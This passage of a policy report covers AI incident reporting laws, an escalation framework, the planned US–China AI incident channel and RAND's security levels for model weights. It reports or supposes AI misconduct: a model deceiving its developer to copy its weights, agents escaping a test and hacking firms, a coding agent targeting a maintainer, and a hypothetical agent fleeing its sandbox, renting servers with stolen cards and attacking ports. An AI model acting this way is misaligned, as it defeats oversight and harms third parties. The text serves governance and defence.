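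No report is due in California, because nobody has died or been injured. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Even if the company had good reason to expect the thieves to attack a hospital the next day, SB 53 would not oblige it to warn anyone. A report would be due if the model had copied its own weights by deceiving its developer, because the fourth category requires no injury.

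New York's law gives the same result. "Reasonable belief" lowers the certainty the company needs, but the company must still believe that someone has come to harm. The new state office can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could perhaps close this gap without another statute.

Now suppose the thieves do attack a hospital in June, and a patient dies. The theft becomes reportable in both states, but the thieves are running the model on their own machines, where the developer has no logs. The developer might not connect the death to its model for months, and the time limit for reporting starts only when it does.

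The laws also differ on the OpenAI breach of July 2026, in which AI agents escaped a test and hacked two companies. The Code's five-day deadline covers cyberattacks, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach if it counted as serious. In California, because no one was killed or injured, the breach would be reportable only under the deception category, which applies or not depending on how the agents got past OpenAI's controls.

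### A framework for deciding when to tell other governments

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether triggers like these catch the incidents they should. They could not test this on records kept under the laws, so they designed a framework for deciding which incidents need an international response, applied it to ten incidents and compared its features with the EU's and California's rules. The framework assigns each incident one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries must coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

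An official works through eight criteria in order:

1. **Cause:** Did AI contribute to the incident, and with what confidence can anyone say so?
2. **Scope:** Does existing law exclude this area, as it often does for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation:** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave secure storage, or did its developer lose control of it?
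4. **Pattern:** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
5. **Harm:** Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread:** Does containing the incident require several countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversibility:** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

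An incident that meets the third criterion is escalated directly, even if no harm has occurred, so the stolen weights in the example above would qualify at once. Other incidents are usually escalated when they cause severe harm and need cross-border containment. A near miss leads to an alert, as does an incident that matters across borders but falls short of severe harm.

Gomez and colleagues chose these criteria from 27 candidates, favouring those that recur in frameworks for fields such as health, finance and cybersecurity. They left out intent, partly because officials can rarely establish it early on. This could make it easier for rival governments to notify each other, since they could describe an event without accusing anyone. They also left out how autonomous the system is, because they thought the loss-of-control trigger covers the cases that matter.

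### Ten incidents and their results

For each incident, the team asked whether the framework would have triggered escalation, under which criterion, and on what evidence available at the time. It then varied facts such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer to find where the result would change.

| Incident | Result | Relevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A Chinese-linked, state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
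| 2. Thousands of users made sexualised images of real people, including minors, with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Many small harms assessed together |
| 3. Researchers entered an exposed database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert | Near miss involving 1.5 million authentication tokens |
| 4. Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Many small harms assessed together |
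| 5. A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| 6. Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| 7. The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
| 8. OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI might have given warning but did not cause the harm |
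| 9. Russian military intelligence funded campaigns that spread AI-generated fake news | Escalate | A pattern of irreversible, cross-border harm |
| 10. A linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | A pattern of irreversible, cross-border harm |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which the role of AI was clear, and less well on slow harms and near misses. In the Grok and chatbot-user cases, nobody could tell whether the harm from a single image or conversation would have happened without AI, but grouping the events showed their scale.

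Gomez and colleagues recorded both of those cases as passing the severity test, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for adding those scores together. On a literal reading of the criteria, both incidents should probably have been alerts, so the team seems to have escalated them because it thought the harms were serious.

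The espionage case also required some judgement, because the paper's summary of the immediate triggers does not mention cyberattacks. The case is also an awkward model for relations between rivals. If the United States applied the framework to a channel with China, it would have to coordinate its response with the government it suspected of sponsoring the attack.

The exercise is fairly weak evidence of the framework's accuracy. Gomez and colleagues picked the incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results, with no outside standard for a correct answer. They acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might reach different conclusions, and they suggest exercises with several groups. The ten incidents are also not fully separate, since the AI Incident Database entry for the network in incident 10 also appears under incident 9. Because all ten are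 prominent cases, the test cannot show how many false alarms the framework would raise among the far more numerous ordinary incidents.

### Four reasons why triggers miss incidents

Readers can check the criticism of existing laws against the legal texts, so it depends less on the test. Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that they expect to cause systematic under-detection.

The first is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model give instructions for a weapon, or find that its weights are gone, without seeing what happens next. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. The condition they quote from SB 53 for stolen weights includes property damage, but it comes from the whistleblower chapter. The reporting duty,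 which Sidhu and colleagues quote, is narrower, so the criticism applies even more strongly to it. Gomez and colleagues also claim that California's deception clause is the only working trigger that needs no confirmed harm, but they seem to overlook the Code's five-day deadline for theft.

A second weakness comes from judging each incident alone. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, or roughly 160,000 a day at that rate. Each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but the team thought the images together reached 4 or 5. SB 53 measures catastrophic harm by "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers technology failures at financial firms, does require companies to combine incidents with the same root cause.

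Thresholds can also be too vague or too high to use. Before an engineer could monitor for a breach of fundamental rights, someone would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would infringe each one and find signs of it in the company's data. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but a breach that harmed 10,000 users less severely would fall below both. DORA's thresholds lie in between:

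- more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected
- disruption for more than 24 hours
- two or more EU countries affected
- a financial impact above €100,000

Regulators could not copy these thresholds unchanged. By Gomez and colleagues' figures, ChatGPT has roughly 700 million weekly users, so 100,000 people is about one user in 7,000. Minor faults in a popular chatbot would constantly exceed that threshold, and most would also meet the two-country one. DORA is still a useful model because a company can measure all four quantities from its own records.

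Finally, the laws are triggered by events, but some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions". They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The true number may be higher, since Mengesha and colleagues used an OpenAI figure of 0.15% for suicidal planning alone. A trigger based on cross-border harm would always be active in such a case, and officials would soon ignore it.

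### Data, definitions and triggers

Gomez and colleagues trace the four patterns to three layers, each of which depends on the one before. The first is data, because somebody must be able to observe what happened. The second is definitions, which determine what counts as an incident, which kinds of harm to recognize and how to score them. The third is triggers, which apply thresholds to the scores. If the definitions contain no category for emotional dependence on a chatbot, nobody can score it, and it will never meet a severity threshold, whatever number is chosen.

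Developers hold much of the data and see dangers first, but they have the least incentive to report them. Gomez and colleagues treat this as an argument for mandatory reporting. But company data are not enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and even complete access to every developer's logs would not have revealed the pattern.

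Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, adapted from finance, for standing conditions. A bank expects some fraud, tracks its losses against a normal level and raises the alarm when they exceed a set limit. An AI developer would similarly track a type of harm and report abnormal changes in how common, severe or widely distributed it was. If the normal rate of a risk sign were 0.07% of users and the limit 0.09%, a rise to 0.10% would require a report. Growth in the number of users would not require one if the rate stayed the same.

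The proposal requires three steps. Companies would first agree on categories, since OpenAI's "risk factors" only partly overlap with the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic measures in Claude conversations. They would then replace occasional studies with continuous measurement, and only afterwards set limits. If the steps happen in the wrong order, each developer will in effect choose its own normal level. Even with agreed levels, a large but steady harm might never trigger a report, because the limits would apply only to changes from the existing rate. Gomez and colleagues would also allow fixed thresholds for particular harms, which could solve this, but someone would have to decide how much harm is too much.

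### What a government needs before it can notify another

A channel between governments first requires a domestic reporting trigger at least as broad as the international one. If the United States promised to tell China about stolen weights, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would provide the information in time. The federal government would depend on intelligence, other laws or voluntary disclosure by a company.

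The report also has to reach the people who run the channel. EU countries must pass Article 73 reports to the Commission, and reports under the Code go directly to its AI Office. Officials in California and New York may pass reports to the federal government but do not have to. IFP's proposed federal reporting law could close this gap.

Sharing the information abroad also requires permission. California's list of recipients covers the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but no foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which the Act does not define. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws, and California's officials must strongly consider trade secrets and national security before sharing them. If the federal government received a report, it would need its own rules for what to remove before notifying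 another country.

Reports in California and New York must give the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. They need not name the model or give the cause of the failure. Under the Code, signatories must report both, though they have until the final report to complete their analysis of the cause, and must keep the relevant records for at least five years. An inspector could later compare those records with what a government had told its counterpart, but would have much less to check with only a short description filed with a state.

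## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They had not yet agreed on what counts as an incident, and no US law reliably ensured that the US government would learn of one. The public text on the channel is a single sentence. More detailed designs come mainly from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, and neither government has said it will use them.

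### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and saw the talks as a specialised channel for AI safety and national security. Beijing gave its science and industry ministries, economic planners and internet regulator only supporting roles. It treated the dialogue more as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks. These different aims would probably have made the talks difficult even if both sides had sent engineers.

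The next attempt began badly on 23 April 2026, when the White House accused China of stealing US AI companies' intellectual property on an industrial scale (Reuters, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*, 2026). The companies suspected Chinese rivals of using thousands of fake accounts to collect the US models' answers, which a developer can use to train its own model.

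Three weeks later, President Trump visited Beijing, and he and President Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that discussions on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors would probably start within four to eight weeks. Trump said the leaders had also discussed "guardrails".

The talks started about eighteen weeks after the summit. In late July the two sides were still settling the dates, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks, which Bessent would lead, were to be the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, according to Chen (2026) in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. In early September, before the talks began, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China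 won the AI race, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*.

### The proposal of 20 September

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) describes it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

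Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the two countries' "first dialogue on AI". According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry described the meeting as part of the regular trade consultations, then in their eighth round. A clear advantage of this arrangement is that the trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention. But it also ties the AI talks to a forum for bargaining, and trade grievances had already derailed the discussion in Geneva.

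Xi then spent three days in the United States. On 24 September he told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The summit ended the next day, apparently without a formal AI agreement, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) analysed the planned incident line on that basis. Late on the night of 25 September, the White House published a list of results that included the dialogue and the channel.

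### Two versions of the agreement

The American version appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The State Council published China's version on 26 September. The same wording is the seventh of eight items in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ in a few words.

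| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Status of the channel | Agreed, still to be set up | Agreed, still to be set up |

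"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House almost certainly meant the American text to cover current models, since Bessent uses the term for them too. Researchers normally use the word for systems far more capable than people, so a literal reader could conclude that the text excludes today's incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use the term.

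The difference in names suggests that the two governments published without agreeing on every word, though it matters little by itself. They would need to agree more closely on a definition of "incident". Neither text defines the term or mentions severity, near misses or stolen models.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, and warned against "illusions" about how far their interests align.

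Chinese coverage varied. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), from the state news agency, mentions the dialogue and the need to prevent misunderstandings but leaves out the channel, and reports Bessent as talking about "artificial intelligence". *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, includes both the channel and "super intelligence". The omission may not be significant, because the state agency's article was a short account of a gala dinner.

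Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump also said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The most specific result concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

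It is unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By 5 December, neither government appears to have reported holding the session. They may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. The leaders are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

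### What the governments have left open

An official who discovered an incident tomorrow would find few instructions in the public record.

| Question | What officials have said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a warning? | A "serious" incident, or one that could affect national security | Where "serious" begins; whether near misses count |
| Whose models does it cover? | Each government warns about its own | Whether a stolen or freely downloaded copy is still a country's "own" |
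| Who sends and receives it? | Bessent has led the talks for the United States | Which agency staffs the line, and whether anyone is on duty at night |
| How fast? | Swiftly | Any deadline in hours or days |
| What happens next? | Nothing | Whether the receiver must reply, help or keep the information secret |

The second row may be the most awkward. EconoTimes reports that Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other about its own models. If a gang in a third country used a downloaded copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to attack American hospitals, Beijing might not know about the attack or have any reason to think the promise applied.

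Governments rarely publish the procedures of a crisis line, so some of this silence is normal, but the gaps seem to go beyond what either side would want to keep secret. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

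### IAPS's proposal for a standing dialogue

IAPS has published two designs that would fill many of the gaps. The broader one is by Godek and Elmgren, who propose a permanent US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue with four functions:

- developing shared definitions and taxonomies for AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's domestic rules
- establishing procedures for notifying each other of incidents
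- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Under the September agreement, the two sides will exchange views on risks, which covers part of the second function. They have also promised the third. Neither government has publicly committed to the first or the fourth. This order is odd, because officials need at least a rough definition of what to report before they can write a notification procedure.

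Godek and Elmgren base their proposed structure on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the US and Chinese defence ministries signed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea. Representatives appointed by each government would run a coordinating group, and subgroups below it would do most of the work. Members would include technical officials, military and civilian cybersecurity specialists, and people from industry. The two countries would introduce the structure in phases.

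Existing defence channels would still handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous drone straying toward a warship. These channels are the MMCA, the annual policy talks between the two defence ministries, and the Defense Telephone Link, a direct line between the ministries. Sailors and pilots already use the MMCA to discuss close encounters, so this arrangement avoids creating a second forum for the same incidents.

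### IAPS's notification channel

Elmgren and Koh describe the narrower design, which deals only with urgent warnings, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They wrote this preview of a longer report after the Beijing summit and before the September agreement. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response.

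This definition is wider than the OECD's because it includes dangerous events that have not yet caused harm. But it is much narrower in requiring the event to be sudden and large, which excludes gradual problems such as a model whose performance slowly declines. The Philadelphia police tip would fall far below the threshold.

Seven principles govern the channel.

1. It is bilateral, because the United States and China lead in frontier AI and more members would bring higher coordination costs and competing agendas.
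2. It is narrow and in regular use. Officials send only technical information about incidents, but they also hold routine exchanges so that the line does not fall idle between emergencies.
3. It is voluntary and serves only for communication. Neither side takes on an enforceable duty or gains an advantage over the other.
4. It covers shared risks: misuse by non-state actors, malfunction, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders.
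5. Both governments formally recognise it, with provisions for renewal and lasting investment.
6. Civilian agencies run it, since political shocks disrupt military contacts especially easily.
7. It can later take on more subjects, deeper coordination or more countries.

Under the fourth principle, the two governments would handle clearly hostile acts attributed to a state outside this channel. They also would not use the channel to argue over who caused an incident, trade intelligence or dispute AI policy in general. An official could report that a model had attacked a power grid, but could not use the channel to accuse the other government of ordering the attack.

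A three-tier framework would determine when and how officials use the channel. Elmgren and Koh base it on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, draws between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The tiers probably follow the same order. In the first, officials might exchange general findings about a new type of attack. In the second, they might send a warning about a particular event, and in the third, stay in contact while both countries contain it. Elmgren and Koh prefer the term "notification" to "reporting" because companies report to regulators under legal duties, and this channel would create no such duties.

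#### Who would run it

They suggest that the State Department lead the American side, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department already runs the US end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms-control notifications, and has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. CAISI is the government's main contact with frontier developers and tests some of their models before release. A State Department director with a deputy from CAISI would mirror the nuclear centre, whose deputy director is a senior military officer.

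China's Foreign Ministry would be the natural counterpart to the State Department, but it lacks technical expertise. It would so need to work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. The Cyberspace Administration could lead instead, which would give the Americans more direct contact with people who understand the technology. It is both a Communist Party organ and a state agency, and Elmgren and Koh think it should take part only as a state agency.

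The governments have so far taken a different approach, with Bessent's Treasury leading for the United States and China's Commerce Ministry placing the talks under the trade consultations. Neither ministry is an obvious place for a duty officer who can read an incident report at any hour. They could still negotiate the channel and then hand it to other agencies, as finance ministries sometimes do with subjects that first come up in trade talks.

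### First test: an escaped agent

Suppose that at 02:00 on a Saturday in March 2027, a US company finds that one of its AI agents has left its test environment. The agent has copied its own weights to servers in Singapore, which it rented with stolen card details. It is now breaking into the networks of shipping companies, including one that schedules cranes at the Chinese port of Ningbo.

The channel is meant for shared risks, including loss of control. The event is sudden, the agent's behaviour is unexpected, and property is in danger. But it is doubtful whether one compromised shipping company calls for a "large-scale" response. If the cranes have stopped by noon, the event will clearly qualify, but officials who read the definition strictly would have waited ten hours to send a warning. Because the channel is voluntary, US officials can send one early without proving that the event qualifies.

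The warning still has to go through five steps. The company tells CAISI, CAISI tells the State Department, the State Department tells the Foreign Ministry in Beijing, and the ministry tells the Cyberspace Administration, which tells the port. If each step took an hour, the port would hear at 07:00. If CAISI could contact the Cyberspace Administration directly, there would be three steps and the port would hear at 05:00. This is a good argument for connecting the technical agencies to each other and informing the diplomats in parallel.

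The first step is also the least certain, because the laws in California and New York might not require the company to report the escape, and if they did, the company would have days to do so. Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel anyway because waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long.

The US message would give the time of the escape, the addresses of the servers and how the port's engineers could recognise the agent. Describing the software flaw that the agent was exploiting would make the message more useful, but Chinese hackers could use the same flaw against American ports. US officials would probably want it fixed at home first, which would leave the Chinese port exposed in the meantime.

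To judge whether the break-in was an accident, Beijing's investigators could compare the addresses and times with the port's own logs. A match would confirm where the intrusion came from but could not rule out a deliberate attack with a prepared excuse. A warning that arrived before the cranes stopped would be more convincing, since attackers seldom help their victims stop an attack. Previous exchanges would also help, because Chinese officials would know whether earlier American messages had been accurate. The design handles this event fairly well, provided someone in the US government hears about it in time.

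### Second test: a suspected state cyberattack

Suppose water-treatment plants in three US states lose control of their pumps on the same morning. The attackers used an AI agent built on a Chinese model that anyone can download. US intelligence analysts suspect a Chinese military unit but will need weeks to be confident.

The exclusion applies to incidents that are both clearly hostile and attributed to a state. On the first morning, this attack is plainly hostile, but nobody has attributed it. US officials could therefore send a factual message naming the model, describing the failure and asking whether Chinese water plants had seen anything similar. If the culprits were criminals, both countries would gain, because China might have victims of its own or the model's developer might recognise the method.

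If the Chinese military was responsible, the same message would show it how much the investigators had found. American officials would know this and would probably not send it. This is a serious weakness in the design, because it gives officials a strong reason to keep silent when a criminal attack looks like a state attack, which is one of the cases where a quick technical exchange could do most to prevent a dangerous mistake.

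Removing the exclusion would probably fill the channel with accusations and give Beijing good reason to stop answering. The exclusion also avoids a problem in Gomez and colleagues' framework, under which a government may have to coordinate with a suspected attacker. But the exclusion requires a rule for cases where suspicion grows partway through an incident. Someone must have the authority to move the conversation to political or military leaders, and both sides should know whether the technical line stays open meanwhile.

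The channel for AI incidents may eventually be able to move to the two militaries. The Chinese text of September adds that they will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but it does not mention AI or cyberattacks in that context.

### Unanswered calls and cancelled talks

Existing US–China hotlines have a poor record, which Elmgren and Koh give as a reason for building a separate one. Nobody in Beijing answered American calls on the leaders' hotline after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island in 2001. A call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice. China left the link unused when the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan in 2022, and again in 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

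The notice period is the easiest of these problems to solve, because it is a procedural rule and a dedicated line could have staff on duty at all hours. The unanswered calls are harder to fix, because the cause was probably political and better equipment would not have helped. In both cases China held the United States responsible for Chinese deaths, and its leaders may not yet have decided what to say. An accident with a civilian AI system might be easier to discuss, as long as no one had died.

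IAPS proposes routine use and civilian management to protect the channel from political disruption. Elmgren and Koh do not claim that these would make it immune. Civilian status seems to offer limited protection, because China suspended climate talks as well as military ones in response to the 2022 Taiwan visit.

China cancelled the MMCA meetings along with other military talks, and they resumed only in April 2024, after about 20 months. This complicates the use of the MMCA as a model for an AI channel. The resumption supports the claim that Washington and Beijing return to narrow, practical talks when relations improve, but such a long gap matters more for an emergency line than for a meeting about safe conduct at sea. An AI channel would be most valuable during the kind of dispute in which China has previously stopped talking. Formal recognition and a fixed renewal date might make it politically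 harder to abandon the channel, though probably not by much.

### Whether both sides see the same danger

American officials also worry that China will demand something in return for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither government can use participation as leverage if both believe they need the channel. They see signs of that belief on both sides. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos seems to have changed the Trump administration's view of frontier risks, and an executive order on oversight of frontier models followed. China's national emergency plan now includes AI, and Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern.

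Chinese opinion outside the leadership is mixed. The IAPS design covers misuse by non-state actors, which is where Tsinghua CISS prefers to start. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, the centre's notice of a comparative study, called the leaders' exchanges on AI in Beijing "constructive". Fudan University (2026) published a similar assessment, which described the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising and credited the Beijing summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework. These statements are close to official policy, so they are better evidence of what Beijing is willing to let others say in public than of what it would do in a crisis.

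State media and commentators were more suspicious before the September summit. According to Asia Times (2026), they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. A government that believes the other side is asking from weakness has a reason to demand concessions in return for talks.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether China won concessions in exchange for the AI channel, because the September summit also produced a plan for reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and extended earlier trade arrangements. The United States made no visible concession on chips.

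### The risk of revealing weaknesses

Even a short notification can reveal to a rival that a company's controls failed, what the model was able to do, and how quickly the government noticed. A company might fear losing trade secrets, and a security agency might fear exposing how it detects incidents, so both would have reason to argue for delaying notification until they knew more.

IAPS proposes keeping messages technical and letting each government decide what it sends. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, similarly thinks cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. In the case of the Ningbo agent, a list of server addresses would help the port a good deal without revealing anything about how the model works. But if a model is stolen, investigators may want to keep the thief's location and methods secret,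 and without those details China would learn little more from a warning than that it should be careful.

Discretion over whether to report also means that neither government can break the agreement by staying silent. If the United States learned of the Ningbo agent at 02:00 and told nobody, China could complain of bad behavior but not of a broken commitment. This discretion makes the channel acceptable to both governments, but it limits what the channel can contribute to verification.

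### Chip controls before Shenzhen

On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures extend to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Chinese commentators had expected further controls since the summer, and, according to Asia Times, most thought they would push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency.

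The obvious reply is to keep chips and safety separate, as the negotiators did in Manhattan. So far this has worked better than a sceptic might have expected. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead, and Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on human control of weapons. But one meeting is limited evidence, and Beijing had other reasons to avoid a public quarrel, since it was hosting the region's leaders and the tariff cuts were still unfinished.

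The separation may be harder to keep up at the technical level. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies needed to maintain their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If the US warns Chinese officials about one of those models, they will have to judge whether the warning is a safety notice or part of the case for the next round of controls.

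### What a later inspector could use

A notification is a government's own account of an event, and the other side may be unable to check it. The review after an incident, the fourth function in Godek and Elmgren's dialogue, is the part of the IAPS proposals more useful for verification. Six months after the Ningbo escape, American and Chinese specialists could compare the US message with the port's logs and records from the servers in Singapore, and agree on a written timeline. The timeline would show whether the first message had left out anything important.

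After several such reviews, each government would know how far to trust the other's warnings. Both would also have practised checking statements against independent records, as inspectors would later do on a larger scale with declarations about chips or training runs. However, the reviews would need access to company records, which the United States could not promise without new legislation or the companies' consent.

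## RAND's security levels for model weights

A government that learns that a model has been stolen can warn others, but it cannot get the copy back. The thieves can run the model wherever they find enough chips, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Governments that wanted to prevent this would need a common scale to agree on how well companies must guard their weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND, provides the scale that security specialists and US policy groups now use.

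RAND (2024) focuses on weights because they hold the result of every other costly step. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words of text. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets because they fill terabytes of storage, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's design.

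### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and compiled 38 methods of stealing weights. These fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code, misusing passwords, tampering with suppliers, entering buildings, and bribing or blackmailing staff. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real targets.

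The report then sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, from amateurs to the most capable states. With the experts' help, the researchers scored how feasible each attack method was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A security level is the protection a system needs against one class. A defence usually first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore them.

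| Level | Attackers it should stop | Access to the weights | Site | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and logs | Ordinary cloud data centre | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Storage only on servers; encryption in transit | Guards and visitor logs | Regular training and drills |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Use only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people | Sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Programme to detect insider threats |
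| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing | No personal devices near the weights; protection against eavesdropping | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network | Supervision of everyone inside; rigorous device inspections | Personal protection for key people |

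Each level includes everything below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure does not expose the weights. It says that systems at the first four levels can "likely" stop their attackers, but says only that someone could "plausibly" claim SL5 systems stop most of theirs.

Confidential computing, which appears at SL4, protects weights while a model is running. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine cannot read, and it can issue a signed proof of which code is running there. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, although it was not ready for commercial use in 2024.

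### A limit on outgoing data

The experts disagreed sharply about capping how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware limits output to 100 kilobytes a second. A thief would need about 230 days to copy the model, but researchers inside could still receive more than 15,000 words every second.

A cap on outgoing data is harder to apply to a public chatbot. If 700 million weekly users each received ten answers of two kilobytes, the service would send out 14 terabytes a week, seven times the size of the model. If all of that came from one site, a cap high enough to allow it would also allow the whole model to be copied out in a day. Splitting the traffic among many sites would help, but it would leave more copies to guard. This is probably why some experts thought such caps extremely useful and others thought them ineffective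 and harmful to normal use. RAND exempts models in public service from complete isolation at SL5 and says that serving the public at that level needs more research.

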